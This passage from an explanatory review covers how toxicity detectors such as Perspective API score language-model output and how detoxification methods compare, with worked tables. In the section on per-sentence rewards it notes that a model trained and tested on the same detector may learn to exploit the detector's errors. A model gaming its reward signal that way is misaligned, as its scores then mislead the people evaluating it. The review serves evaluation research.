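which reaches 50% when p is only 2.7%. The same model would score 13% with five continuations per prompt and 94% with 100. Prompts differ in risk, so GPT-3's true share of toxic continuations on harmless prompts was probably higher than 2.7%, but it could still have been far below 50%.

The number of attempts can also distort comparisons between methods. Gehman and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that steers a model away from toxic text during generation, and 25 for the other methods. On harmless prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, at 17%, and the next-lowest was 23%. With 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 37%, so it may not have had the lowest toxicity.

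### How length and unit change the rate

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's sentences are toxic, independently of each other. A toxic sentence scores 0.9 and a harmless one 0.05, and an answer counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

| Length of answers | Score for the answer | Toxic answers | Prompts with a toxic answer in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | that sentence's score | 1% | 22% |
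| Ten sentences | highest sentence score | 9.6% | 92% |
| Ten sentences | highest score in the first five sentences | 4.9% | 72% |
| Ten sentences | mean sentence score | almost 0% | almost 0% |

All four rows describe the same chatbot, so a toxicity rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers are and how the detector combines evidence. Perspective API has no stated aggregation rule, so researchers can't tell in advance whether a longer answer will score higher or lower.

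In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found two problems with stopping continuations after 20 tokens. The text is often too short to judge, and the limit can fall in the middle of a word. For example, a continuation that stops partway through "assistant" can end in a mild swear word, which may trigger the classifier. They therefore repeated their tests with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end.

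The table gives the toxicity probability on harmless prompts for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The filtered versions were trained only on documents that Perspective API had scored at or below a limit.

| Training documents | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, complete sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 37% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 28% | 13% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 20% | 6% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 17% | 4% |

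The longer continuations had lower rates, even though they gave the model more chances to write something toxic. Removing cut-off words probably explains part of this, and dilution could explain some too, but the experiment can't separate these causes because it changed both the length and the endings. The choice of test also affects how well filtering seems to work, since the strictest filter reduced the toxicity probability by 61% in the first test and 89% in the second. Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective API agreed better with human raters on longer continuations.

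A detector can also miss harm when it scores a continuation without its prompt. In their instructions for raters, Welbl and colleagues give the example of a prompt about poor people not deserving to live, which a model might continue with "in nice houses" or "in squalor". The first continuation completes a demeaning claim and the second reverses it, but neither phrase is toxic on its own. A detector that gets only the continuation can't determine which one makes the claim demeaning, just as it can't interpret a bare "Yes".

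### Human ratings of high-scoring text

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of their model. At least three raters judged each continuation, and they could see its prompt. The researchers included many continuations with high toxicity scores and weighted the results to correct for this. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48.

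On average, people also rated the model versions with lower Perspective API scores as less toxic. This is good evidence that the automatic score can distinguish a model that is often toxic from one that rarely is. The score was much less reliable for individual texts from detoxified models. When strongly detoxified models produced continuations that scored above 0.75, raters considered most of them harmless.

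This doesn't require the detector to have become worse. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and scores 10,000 continuations before and after detoxification:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 500 | 20 |
| Toxic continuations flagged | 400 | 16 |
| Harmless continuations flagged | 95 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 14% |

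In this example, true toxicity falls by a factor of 25, but the share of flagged texts falls only from 5.0% to 1.2%, because the detector still flags some harmless texts. Once a model is rarely toxic, its score mostly measures the detector's mistakes. Comparing two such models by their scores may only show which one writes about subjects the detector misjudges.

Only three continuations from the version that combined all three detoxification methods scored 0.75 or more, so its false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The raters found some cases unclear, such as neutral reports about war or crime. Some of their disagreements with Perspective API's scores may come from different interpretations of the instructions.

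### Rescoring the same text with a later version

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API several times, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the API.

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, whose published scores date from 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 changed the other way. They report a net drop of 49% in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a drop of 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

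Many of the score changes look like improvements. The beginning of a sentence that defines arthropods as invertebrate animals went from 0.84 to 0.11, and a question about developing an internet-connected product went from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts containing unusual compound swear words went from below 0.25 to above 0.5. But even if the detector improved, results scored before and after the change can't be compared. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Rescoring the same continuations a few months later gave 23.6%. A new method scored then would have appeared almost ten percentage points better than the published result even if it produced identical text.

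Rescoring only the continuations creates a different distortion. Researchers usually group results by whether the prompt was toxic or harmless, using the scores published in 2020, so the "toxic" group still includes the sentence about arthropods. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts, presumably because many harmless prompts were no longer in that group.

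Researchers rescored results from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that had tested 37 models on 1,000 prompts. HELM's main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that a detector classifies as toxic. HELM had added models at different times and kept their original scores. Rescoring changed the toxic fraction of 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th to 23rd place, when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

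The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. After rescoring, the models ranked 17th and 34th had toxic fractions of 8.3% and 10.1%, so a small change in score could move a model many places. Even if all 5,000 continuations per model were independent, each toxic fraction would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

HELM's procedure may have distorted the ranking more than retraining did. It asked for five continuations per prompt, but its settings probably made some models write the same text five times. HELM counted identical toxic continuations as one but still divided by five. A model that wrote the same toxic continuation five times would therefore have a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt, while one that wrote five different toxic continuations would have 100%.

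For each attribute, Google's reference for programmers lists an overall score for the comment and separate scores for spans. Gehman and colleagues used the overall score, while HELM used the score of the first span. The two are the same if the service returns one span covering the whole text, but if it returns several, an insult in the second span doesn't count toward HELM's score.

### What a decade of Perspective scores measured

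Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective API was never suited to its central role in research. Of the 241 papers in their review, 83 tested it as a detector, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussions and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 examined the service itself. When researchers use it to measure toxicity, its errors carry over into their findings.

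The public definition of toxicity differs from the instructions given to the people who labeled the training data. The definition requires text to be both rude and likely to drive readers away, while the instructions accepted either one. It is also doubtful that toxicity drives readers away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so at least some toxic content seems to keep people reading.

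Researchers have also used the score to measure things it wasn't designed for. When they used it to detect political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this. That limit covers a 20-token continuation but often not a chatbot's whole answer. If the ten-sentence answers in the earlier example had 100 characters per sentence, the detector would process only the first five sentences, and the measured rate would be about half the true one. An insult in the second half of such an answer has no effect on the score. From the outside, this looks like dilution. Scoring each sentence separately would fix it, but a different aggregation rule or a lower threshold wouldn't, because the detector would still never process the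 insult.

**What a score of 0.9 means.** Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which is far more than in any realistic collection. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, a score s can be converted for a collection in which a share π is toxic:

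probability of toxicity = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

| Score | Half the texts are toxic | 7.6% are toxic, as in the news comments | 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 43% | 8% |

A score can be calibrated on one dataset and very misleading on another, which fits the finding that most high-scoring texts from detoxified models were harmless. No single threshold therefore suits every study. Many researchers still converted scores into yes-or-no labels at a value such as 0.5 or 0.7, often without reporting which one.

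### Errors about identity groups and dialects

In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Jigsaw published this result and later ran a public competition on the problem. Retraining seems to have reduced this bias, since Pozzobon and colleagues found that many of the prompts whose scores changed from toxic to harmless contained words such as "black" and "white".

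The same bias can distort the evaluation of a language model. Welbl and colleagues inspected texts from the version trained with the strictest filter and found that 30.2% of its continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". An evaluator who had only the scores could easily conclude that the model was still insulting people.

They also used tweets as prompts to compare dialects. With the unfiltered model, the toxicity probability was 72% after tweets in African American English and 59% after tweets in White-aligned English. With the strictest filter, these fell to 22% and 14%. Human raters found little difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 and 0.10 for the unfiltered model, and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

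This suggests that the detector exaggerated the gap, but the evidence is weak. Humans rated only 100 texts per group, and the standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so the ratings could easily have missed a modest difference. The two measures also aren't directly comparable, because the automatic one depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the human one averages over continuations.

Errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97, and a study in which German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw released little information about the training data or the people who labeled it, so outsiders can't trace the causes of these differences.

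### Using one detector to train and test a model

Developers often used Perspective API to remove high-scoring documents from a model's training data and to train detoxification methods. They then tested the finished model with the same service, a practice Hartmann and colleagues call circular.

Suppose developers use the same detector to filter a model's training data and score its outputs, and the detector wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people. Filtering removes many of those sentences, so the model learns to write fewer of them. Its toxicity score improves, although it has become no less toxic and may be worse at writing about gay people. If the detector also misses demeaning stereotypes that contain no toxic words, they stay in the training data, and the test misses them in the model's outputs.

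Welbl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by filtering their model's output with a separate BERT classifier, but they filtered the training data with Perspective API because it best matched the automatic test. Their human ratings are the more important safeguard. Raters also found the detoxified models less toxic, so the improvement didn't come only from using the same detector twice. The circularity argument is mostly about how large such improvements are and which errors stay hidden, and an independent test can check both.

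### The case for a shared score

Perspective API was free and took about 100 milliseconds per request. Human raters couldn't have judged the 2.5 million continuations that RealToxicityPrompts requires for each model, and reading toxic text all day can harm them. A common score also let researchers compare models from different laboratories without repeating every experiment, as long as the texts were scored around the same time. Because the API was retrained without notice, scores from different years were not reliably comparable.

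Perspective API's scores also agreed fairly well with human judgments on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2, and agreed with the API on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. These samples are small, and simple agreement can be high if most of the texts are harmless.

A stronger defense is that the obvious alternatives were often worse. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labeled 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022. They then tested Perspective API's identity-attack score, publicly available hate-speech models and two general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets, which was below 2% in every sample.

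| Tweets | Perspective API | Best open hate-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |

Perspective API did better than the open models on most of these samples, but only barely in English, and it did much worse in Nigeria. The general-purpose models did worse than Perspective API on every sample in the table. Even the best detector for each sample had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. The detectors often ranked offensive but not hateful tweets above hateful ones.

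The comparison used tweets written by people and a score for identity attacks, so the results are weak evidence about general toxicity in chatbot answers. The general-purpose models also date from 2024, and larger or newer ones might do much better. The comparison mainly shows that a researcher at that time would often have gained little by switching to an open hate-speech model.

Hartmann and colleagues similarly concede that Perspective API's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw, which runs the service, published model descriptions, data and tests of its bias. Closed competitors that publish less may have the same faults or worse.

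### What replaces Perspective API

Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to score new models with Perspective and compare them with models scored earlier.

Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026, so the archive records the output of a late version of the service, not the versions used for most published results. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose versions researchers can keep fixed.

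The alternatives they discuss are already in use, and each has its own problems:

| Tool | Gives a result for | Marks where the harm is | Main weakness as a measuring instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | the whole text, with several toxicity scores | no | learned from Jigsaw's data; covers seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | the whole text, in 13 categories | no | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
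| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | the whole answer, judged against a written policy | no | results depend on the policy's wording |
| General-purpose model as judge | whatever the instructions specify | only if asked | results depend on the model and its instructions |

Researchers can keep a copy of Detoxify, so its scores can stay the same over time. However, its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's intention, so it may make some of the same mistakes as Perspective API, though more consistently. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

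Perspective API offered more detail than most researchers used. Google's *commentanalyzer api*, a technical description of the service, documents an option to request span annotations, which are returned only if the underlying model can produce them. The usual measures discard this information because they keep only the highest score for each prompt.

General-purpose models can mark toxic words when asked, but those tested on TRuST were much better at judging a whole text than at marking the right spans. Streaming guards such as Stream Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard 2.0 show roughly where an answer becomes unsafe, but they aren't specific to toxicity. An evaluator can also run Detoxify on each sentence and report the share of toxic sentences and the share of answers with at least one. This would locate an open insult in a long answer, but Detoxify would score each sentence without the context that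 sometimes determines whether it is toxic.

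## Detoxification experiments with token-level and whole-text signals

Detoxification means changing a language model, its decoding or its finished text so that the output is less toxic. Every method needs a signal of what is toxic, and that signal can cover a token, a sentence or a whole text. If finer signals are better, they should reduce toxicity more or damage harmless text less. Researchers have tried finer signals in training, decoding, the model's hidden states and rewriting, but these signals have outperformed coarser ones in only some comparisons.

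### A reward for each sentence

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scoring program gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which part earned it, so in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave a reward after every sentence.

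Let P(y₁…yⱼ) be Perspective API's toxicity score for the first j sentences. The single reward for an answer of n sentences is 1 − P(y₁…yₙ). The reward for sentence j is the change it makes to the score:

rⱼ = P(y₁…yⱼ₋₁) − P(y₁…yⱼ)

Here are the rewards for the spreadsheet answer, with invented scores and a starting score of 0:

| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The formula counts the header row." | 0.02 | −0.02 |
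| "Only an idiot would miss that." | 0.60 | −0.58 |
| "Change A1 to A2 and the total will be right." | 0.40 | +0.20 |

This signal assigns nearly all of the penalty to the insult. It rewards the last sentence only because that sentence dilutes the insult, a fault that carries over from the whole-text score used to compute the signal.

The three rewards add up to −0.40, which is the single reward of 0.60 minus 1. The same relation holds for every answer because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum. Both schemes therefore rank complete answers in the same order, unless the training algorithm discounts later rewards. The only difference is that the per-sentence rewards show which sentence changed the score, which should make learning faster.

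Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and continuations of up to 48 tokens. Toxicity in the table is the expected maximum over four continuations per prompt. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is low when another language model, here GPT-2 XL, gives the text a high probability. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer token choice during decoding.

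| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.8 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.8 |
| Training with one reward per answer | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| Training with a reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Rewarding each sentence separately cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward for the whole text, and barely affected fluency. This is good evidence that a finer signal works better, because the model, prompts and scoring program were the same in both cases. However, toxicity fell much faster with per-sentence rewards, so longer training might have closed some or all of the gap.

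Perspective API supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to exploit the API's errors. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of these continuations. A 48-token text has only two or three sentences, so the result is weak evidence about long answers, where many more sentences could be responsible for a single reward.

The same paper gives a practical reason for choosing sentences over smaller units. In a separate question-answering experiment, annotators marked factual errors and irrelevant passages. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers gave the reward for factual accuracy once per sentence.

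### Weighting tokens in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen as better and one rejected. It compares the model's current probability for each token, π(yₜ), with the probability before training, π_ref(yₜ), and adds up the differences over the answer:

φ(y) = γ × Σ log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

The constant γ sets the strength. Training minimizes −log σ(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. This makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but it treats every token of the rejected answer alike. If the spreadsheet answer were the rejected one, DPO would penalize "Change A1 to A2" as much as the insult.

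Li and colleagues used SCM, their streaming guard, to give each token of the rejected answer a weight sₜ between 0 and 1:

φₛ(y) = γ × Σ sₜ × log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

With every weight at 1, this is ordinary DPO. Tokens with a weight of 0 are ignored, so training mostly discourages the tokens that SCM scores as harmful. The researchers applied both versions to a Llama 3.1 model retrained to stop refusing requests. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The harmlessness column averages the scores for five categories: social bias, pornographic content, emotional harm, physical harm and insults.

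| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| DPO with token weights | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Token weights raised harmlessness by one point over ordinary DPO and lowered helpfulness by about 0.2 points. However, the test used a single judge, GPT-4.1, and was probably very small. In three of the five categories, every published average is an exact multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each had only ten graded answers. Ordinary DPO lowered the harmlessness score for insults from 7.5 to 6.5, which could be chance in so small a sample.

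The weights in this experiment also do two things at once. They redirect the push against rejected answers, and because they never exceed 1, they weaken it overall. Giving all tokens the same reduced weight would show whether it matters where the push falls. Even then, we would learn little about single words, because SCM learned from labels that cover all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues call this experiment preliminary.

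### Reweighting the next token

Other methods leave the model's weights alone and change its output one token at a time. The best known is DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the base model and two smaller or equally large helpers: an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the rule for combining them:

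P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength. Suppose a model has written "Anyone who missed that is" and only three words can follow. With α = 1 and invented probabilities, one step looks like this:

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × expert / anti-expert | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
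| tired | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.63 |
| new | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.450 | 0.35 |
| stupid | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.026 | 0.02 |

The probability of "stupid" falls from 30% to 2%, and with α = 2 it would fall to about 0.1%. The model then picks a word and repeats the calculation for the next one.

DExperts adjusts generation at each token without needing token-level labels. Its expert and anti-expert models are trained on comments labeled as a whole, either toxic or non-toxic, and the difference between their predictions provides a signal at every token. Both models also process the preceding text, so in principle they could make "grandchild" less likely after "People your age usually need a". Whether they do depends on how many such remarks were in the anti-expert's training data.

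MIL-Decoding, which Zhang and Wan published in 2023, also gets token scores from labels on whole texts. It uses multiple-instance learning, the approach in the locksmith story, to train a model that scores each token in context. It then uses these scores to make toxic tokens less likely during decoding. Like other models trained this way, the scoring model may be poor at locating the toxicity within a text.

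**DSCD** needs no helper models. In Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, the contrast comes from different layers of the same model. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, and the last one normally determines the next token. Applying the output step to an earlier layer gives that layer's own prediction. The method then works as follows:

1. It compares the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer, and calls the layer where they differ most the toxic layer, T. This layer stays the same for the whole text.
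2. At each token, it finds the layer whose prediction differs most from that of T and calls it the safety layer, S.
3. It also finds the layer whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer, E, and calls it the hallucination layer, H.
4. It combines the predictions into q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T, and favors tokens for which log(q_E / q_B) is high. Tokens that the last layer considers very unlikely stay excluded.

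The labels are optimistic because step 2 looks for the layer that differs most from the toxic layer, without checking whether that layer's prediction is safe.

Dong and colleagues compare DSCD with DINM, an earlier method that also picks one toxic layer per text but edits the model's weights there. The table gives the average share of answers to adversarial requests that a RoBERTa classifier labeled safe, and a fluency score based on short word sequences, where higher is better.

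| Method | Llama 2 7B: safe / fluency | Mistral 7B: safe / fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.5% / 7.33 | 43.3% / 7.22 |
| DSCD | 65.9% / 6.87 | 51.3% / 6.03 |
| DINM | 95.2% / 5.85 | 74.8% / 4.57 |
| Both | 98.8% / 5.11 | 78.5% / 4.51 |

Dong and colleagues criticize DINM for locating toxicity too coarsely, but DINM was far more effective than their method, DSCD. Because DINM edits weights and DSCD only adjusts predictions, the comparison can't show which kind of signal is better. It does suggest that an intervention's strength can matter more than its precision. DSCD preserved more of the model's fluency, and adding it to DINM raised safety by less than four points. The requests covered harmful content in general, so the results may not apply to insults.

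**Soft contrastive decoding** returns to a toxic helper model but uses it to clean up training data. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, have one model rewrite hateful posts according to instructions, while a small model trained on such posts shows which tokens to avoid. At each step, the method measures how far the two models' predictions diverge, δ, and converts this into a strength:

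α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

A divergence of 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.09, and a divergence of 1 gives α ≈ 0.41. The method then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favors most compared with the main model. With a larger α, it lowers the scores of more tokens, and each by a larger amount. All other tokens keep their scores, which is meant to preserve fluency.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten posts and had it continue prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly implicit statements. The table gives the fine-tuned model's toxicity probability for the kinds of hate that the training posts covered, based on 25 continuations per prompt scored with Detoxify. Similarity compares the rewritten posts with the originals.

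| How the posts were rewritten | Toxicity probability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.54 | – |
| Instructions only | 0.48 | 0.845 |
| Instructions and soft contrastive decoding | 0.26 | 0.847 |
| The same, keeping the best of three versions | 0.28 | 0.869 |

The second and third rows differ only in the control over tokens, which nearly halved the toxicity probability without moving the posts further from their original meaning. Detoxify helped choose the best version in the last row, but it was not used in the rewriting for the third, so that gain doesn't come from using the same detector for rewriting and evaluation.

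The rewriting model in this test had 3 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, contrastive decoding had almost no effect and slightly reduced text quality. Larger models apparently follow the instructions well enough that a token signal from a small helper adds little. If that trend continues, the method may not help much with current models, which are far larger.

### Steering single tokens or the whole text

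Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, compared units more directly, by making the same kind of change to a model's hidden states at some tokens or at all of them. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool behind NExT-Guard, to find features that respond to toxic language. Each feature has a direction v in the hidden state, and steering subtracts a multiple of it:

new hidden state = h − αv

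The researchers tried three rules for when to subtract:

| Rule | Where the hidden state changes |
|---|---|
| Constant | at every token, in every text |
| Per input | at every token, but only in texts where some token activates the feature |
| Per token | only at the tokens that activate the feature |

In the spreadsheet answer, the per-input rule could alter all three sentences because of the word "idiot", while the per-token rule would leave most of the advice unchanged.

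They tested the rules on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Detoxify to score one 20-token continuation per prompt. On GPT-2, the average toxicity score was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with steering per token than with steering per input. On Gemma, steering per token worked better at layer 20, while steering per input worked better at layer 10.

Timing is one possible reason for the weaker results. If a feature responds to an insult the model has just written, changing the hidden state at that token can affect only the words that follow. A rule that covers the whole text also changes tokens where the feature is inactive, including those just before the next insult. However, timing wouldn't explain the result at Gemma's layer 20. Depth alone doesn't explain it either, since steering per token also did badly at a late layer of GPT-2.

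The three steering methods chose features differently, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Steering per input used only the most active feature in each text, while steering per token used every feature that passed its threshold. For constant steering, the researchers tried the features one by one and reported the best.

The broader rules did more damage to GPT-2's writing. Constant steering brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero at high strengths, but nearly all of the model's output was incoherent from a strength of 1.5 upward, so the low scores mean little. Both selective rules kept more of the text at least partly coherent. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before under most settings. The one clear exception was per-input steering at layer 20 and the highest strength.

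Finer features didn't help either. A wider autoencoder splits a general feature into several specific ones, much as insults might be split into those about looks and those about intelligence. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity after steering Gemma was 0.062 higher on average. Steering with the sum of the related directions cut the difference to 0.01.

A model that couldn't discuss slurs would be worse at counterspeech, but toxicity scores don't measure this ability. Steering per token largely preserved it when Goyal and colleagues asked a chat version of Gemma where swear words come from and why slurs are harmful. The model answered much as it had without steering, but with some of the offensive words censored or altered. However, the researchers had identified the features to steer using profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, and they acknowledge that this may overlook toxicity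 that depends on context.

### Masking and replacing toxic words

A program can repair a finished text instead of controlling the model while it writes. The usual procedure hides the toxic words and has a language model fill the gaps. *XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "An ugly life for an ugly man." The method hides both uses of "ugly" and produces "An amazing life for an ordinary man." The new sentence is polite, but its meaning has changed.

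The method first traces how much each token contributed to a classifier's toxicity prediction and masks the tokens above a threshold. It then fills the gaps using a base model, an expert and an anti-expert, combined almost as in DExperts. Finally, it generates several versions and keeps the one whose tokens contribute least to toxicity. The classifier supplies all the token scores, so the method needs no marked spans.

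An older method called MaRCo fills gaps in the same way but hides the words on which its toxic and non-toxic models disagree most. Comparing the two methods shows how much it matters which words are hidden. The table gives average Perspective scores on four test sets.

| Texts | Original | MaRCo | XDetox without the final choice | XDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of microaggressions | 0.258 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
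| Posts with social bias | 0.342 | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| Hate written to fool detectors | 0.555 | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
| Jigsaw competition comments | 0.738 | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.189 |

Most of the improvement over MaRCo comes from hiding different words, and choosing among several versions adds only a little. Better token scores therefore help when the method replaces tokens. Human raters also preferred XDetox for fluency and low toxicity, although some margins were only a few percentage points. Lee and colleagues report high similarity to the original texts but admit that some rewrites lose the meaning. Similarity scores can miss this because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

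### When the marked words are gone

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used the spans in their ToxicSpans dataset to check what rewriting programs do to the words people had marked. They compared two versions of T5, a language model that turns one text into another. CAE-T5 was trained on large separate collections of toxic and civil comments, while SED-T5 was trained on 2,222 toxic comments that crowd workers had paraphrased politely. The first two rows of the table cover only comments with at least one marked span.

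| Result on ToxicSpans | CAE-T5 | SED-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed at least part of every marked span | 97% | 62% |
| Did so, and a classifier judged the rewrite non-toxic | 92% | 55% |
| Similarity to the original comment | 0.35 | 0.82 |

CAE-T5 removed nearly all the marked words, but largely by writing different comments. SED-T5 kept most of the content, including many of the insults. A program could get a perfect score for removing toxic spans by replacing every comment with unrelated harmless text, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of how much of the original meaning is preserved.

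The gap between the first two rows consists of rewrites that changed every marked span but still counted as toxic. For SED-T5, they were about one in eight of the rewrites that changed every span. Some presumably replaced one insult with another. In others, the rest of the sentence may have been toxic. For example, changing "Those idiots from Northtown can't drive" to "Those people from Northtown can't drive" removes the insult but keeps the demeaning claim. The true share of such cases could be higher, because a classifier may miss a claim like this.

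Comments without any toxic span are even harder to detoxify. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call this a possible "mission impossible", because the only way to make such a comment civil may be to change its message. In a larger set of comments, their span detector found no toxic words in about two-thirds. The published rates imply that CAE-T5 made about 71% of those comments non-toxic, as measured by the classifier, compared with 83% of comments with a span. For SED-T5, the figures are about 45% and 67%. On ToxicSpans, leaving out the comments without spans made little difference, so the pattern may depend on the dataset.

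People are much better at removing explicit words. The span detector found toxic words in 1,354 of the comments that crowd workers paraphrased, and only six of the polite versions kept any of those words. One of these changed "he's not that stupid" to "he's not stupid", which keeps the marked word but is less insulting. The detector also flagged 93 of the polite versions. Some were still rude, such as a question about how narcissistic somebody had to be, and others were false alarms about words like "useless".

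### DExperts on implicit toxicity

Surana and colleagues tested whether token-level control also works on implicit toxicity. They ran GPT-2 Small on RealToxicityPrompts with and without DExperts, then on ToxiGen with DExperts only. Perspective API scored one continuation per prompt.

| Test | Continuations scoring 0.5 or more | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 alone | 4.2% | 0.2 seconds |
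| RealToxicityPrompts, with DExperts | 0.0% | 2.0 seconds |
| ToxiGen, with DExperts | 1.5% | 3.2 seconds |

Surana and colleagues interpret the 1.5% as a "robustness gap" between explicit and implicit toxicity. But they didn't run GPT-2 alone on ToxiGen, so the result doesn't show how much DExperts reduced toxicity there. If GPT-2's rate without DExperts was 10%, the method removed most of the toxicity, and if it was 1.5%, the method had no effect. The ToxiGen continuations could also be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20. Because Perspective API often misses implicit toxicity, the true rate could be well above 1.5%.

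Shao and colleagues supply the missing comparison, with larger models and a different detector. On ToxiGen prompts about the groups covered by their training posts, DExperts changed the toxicity probability as follows:

| Model | Alone | With DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.29 |

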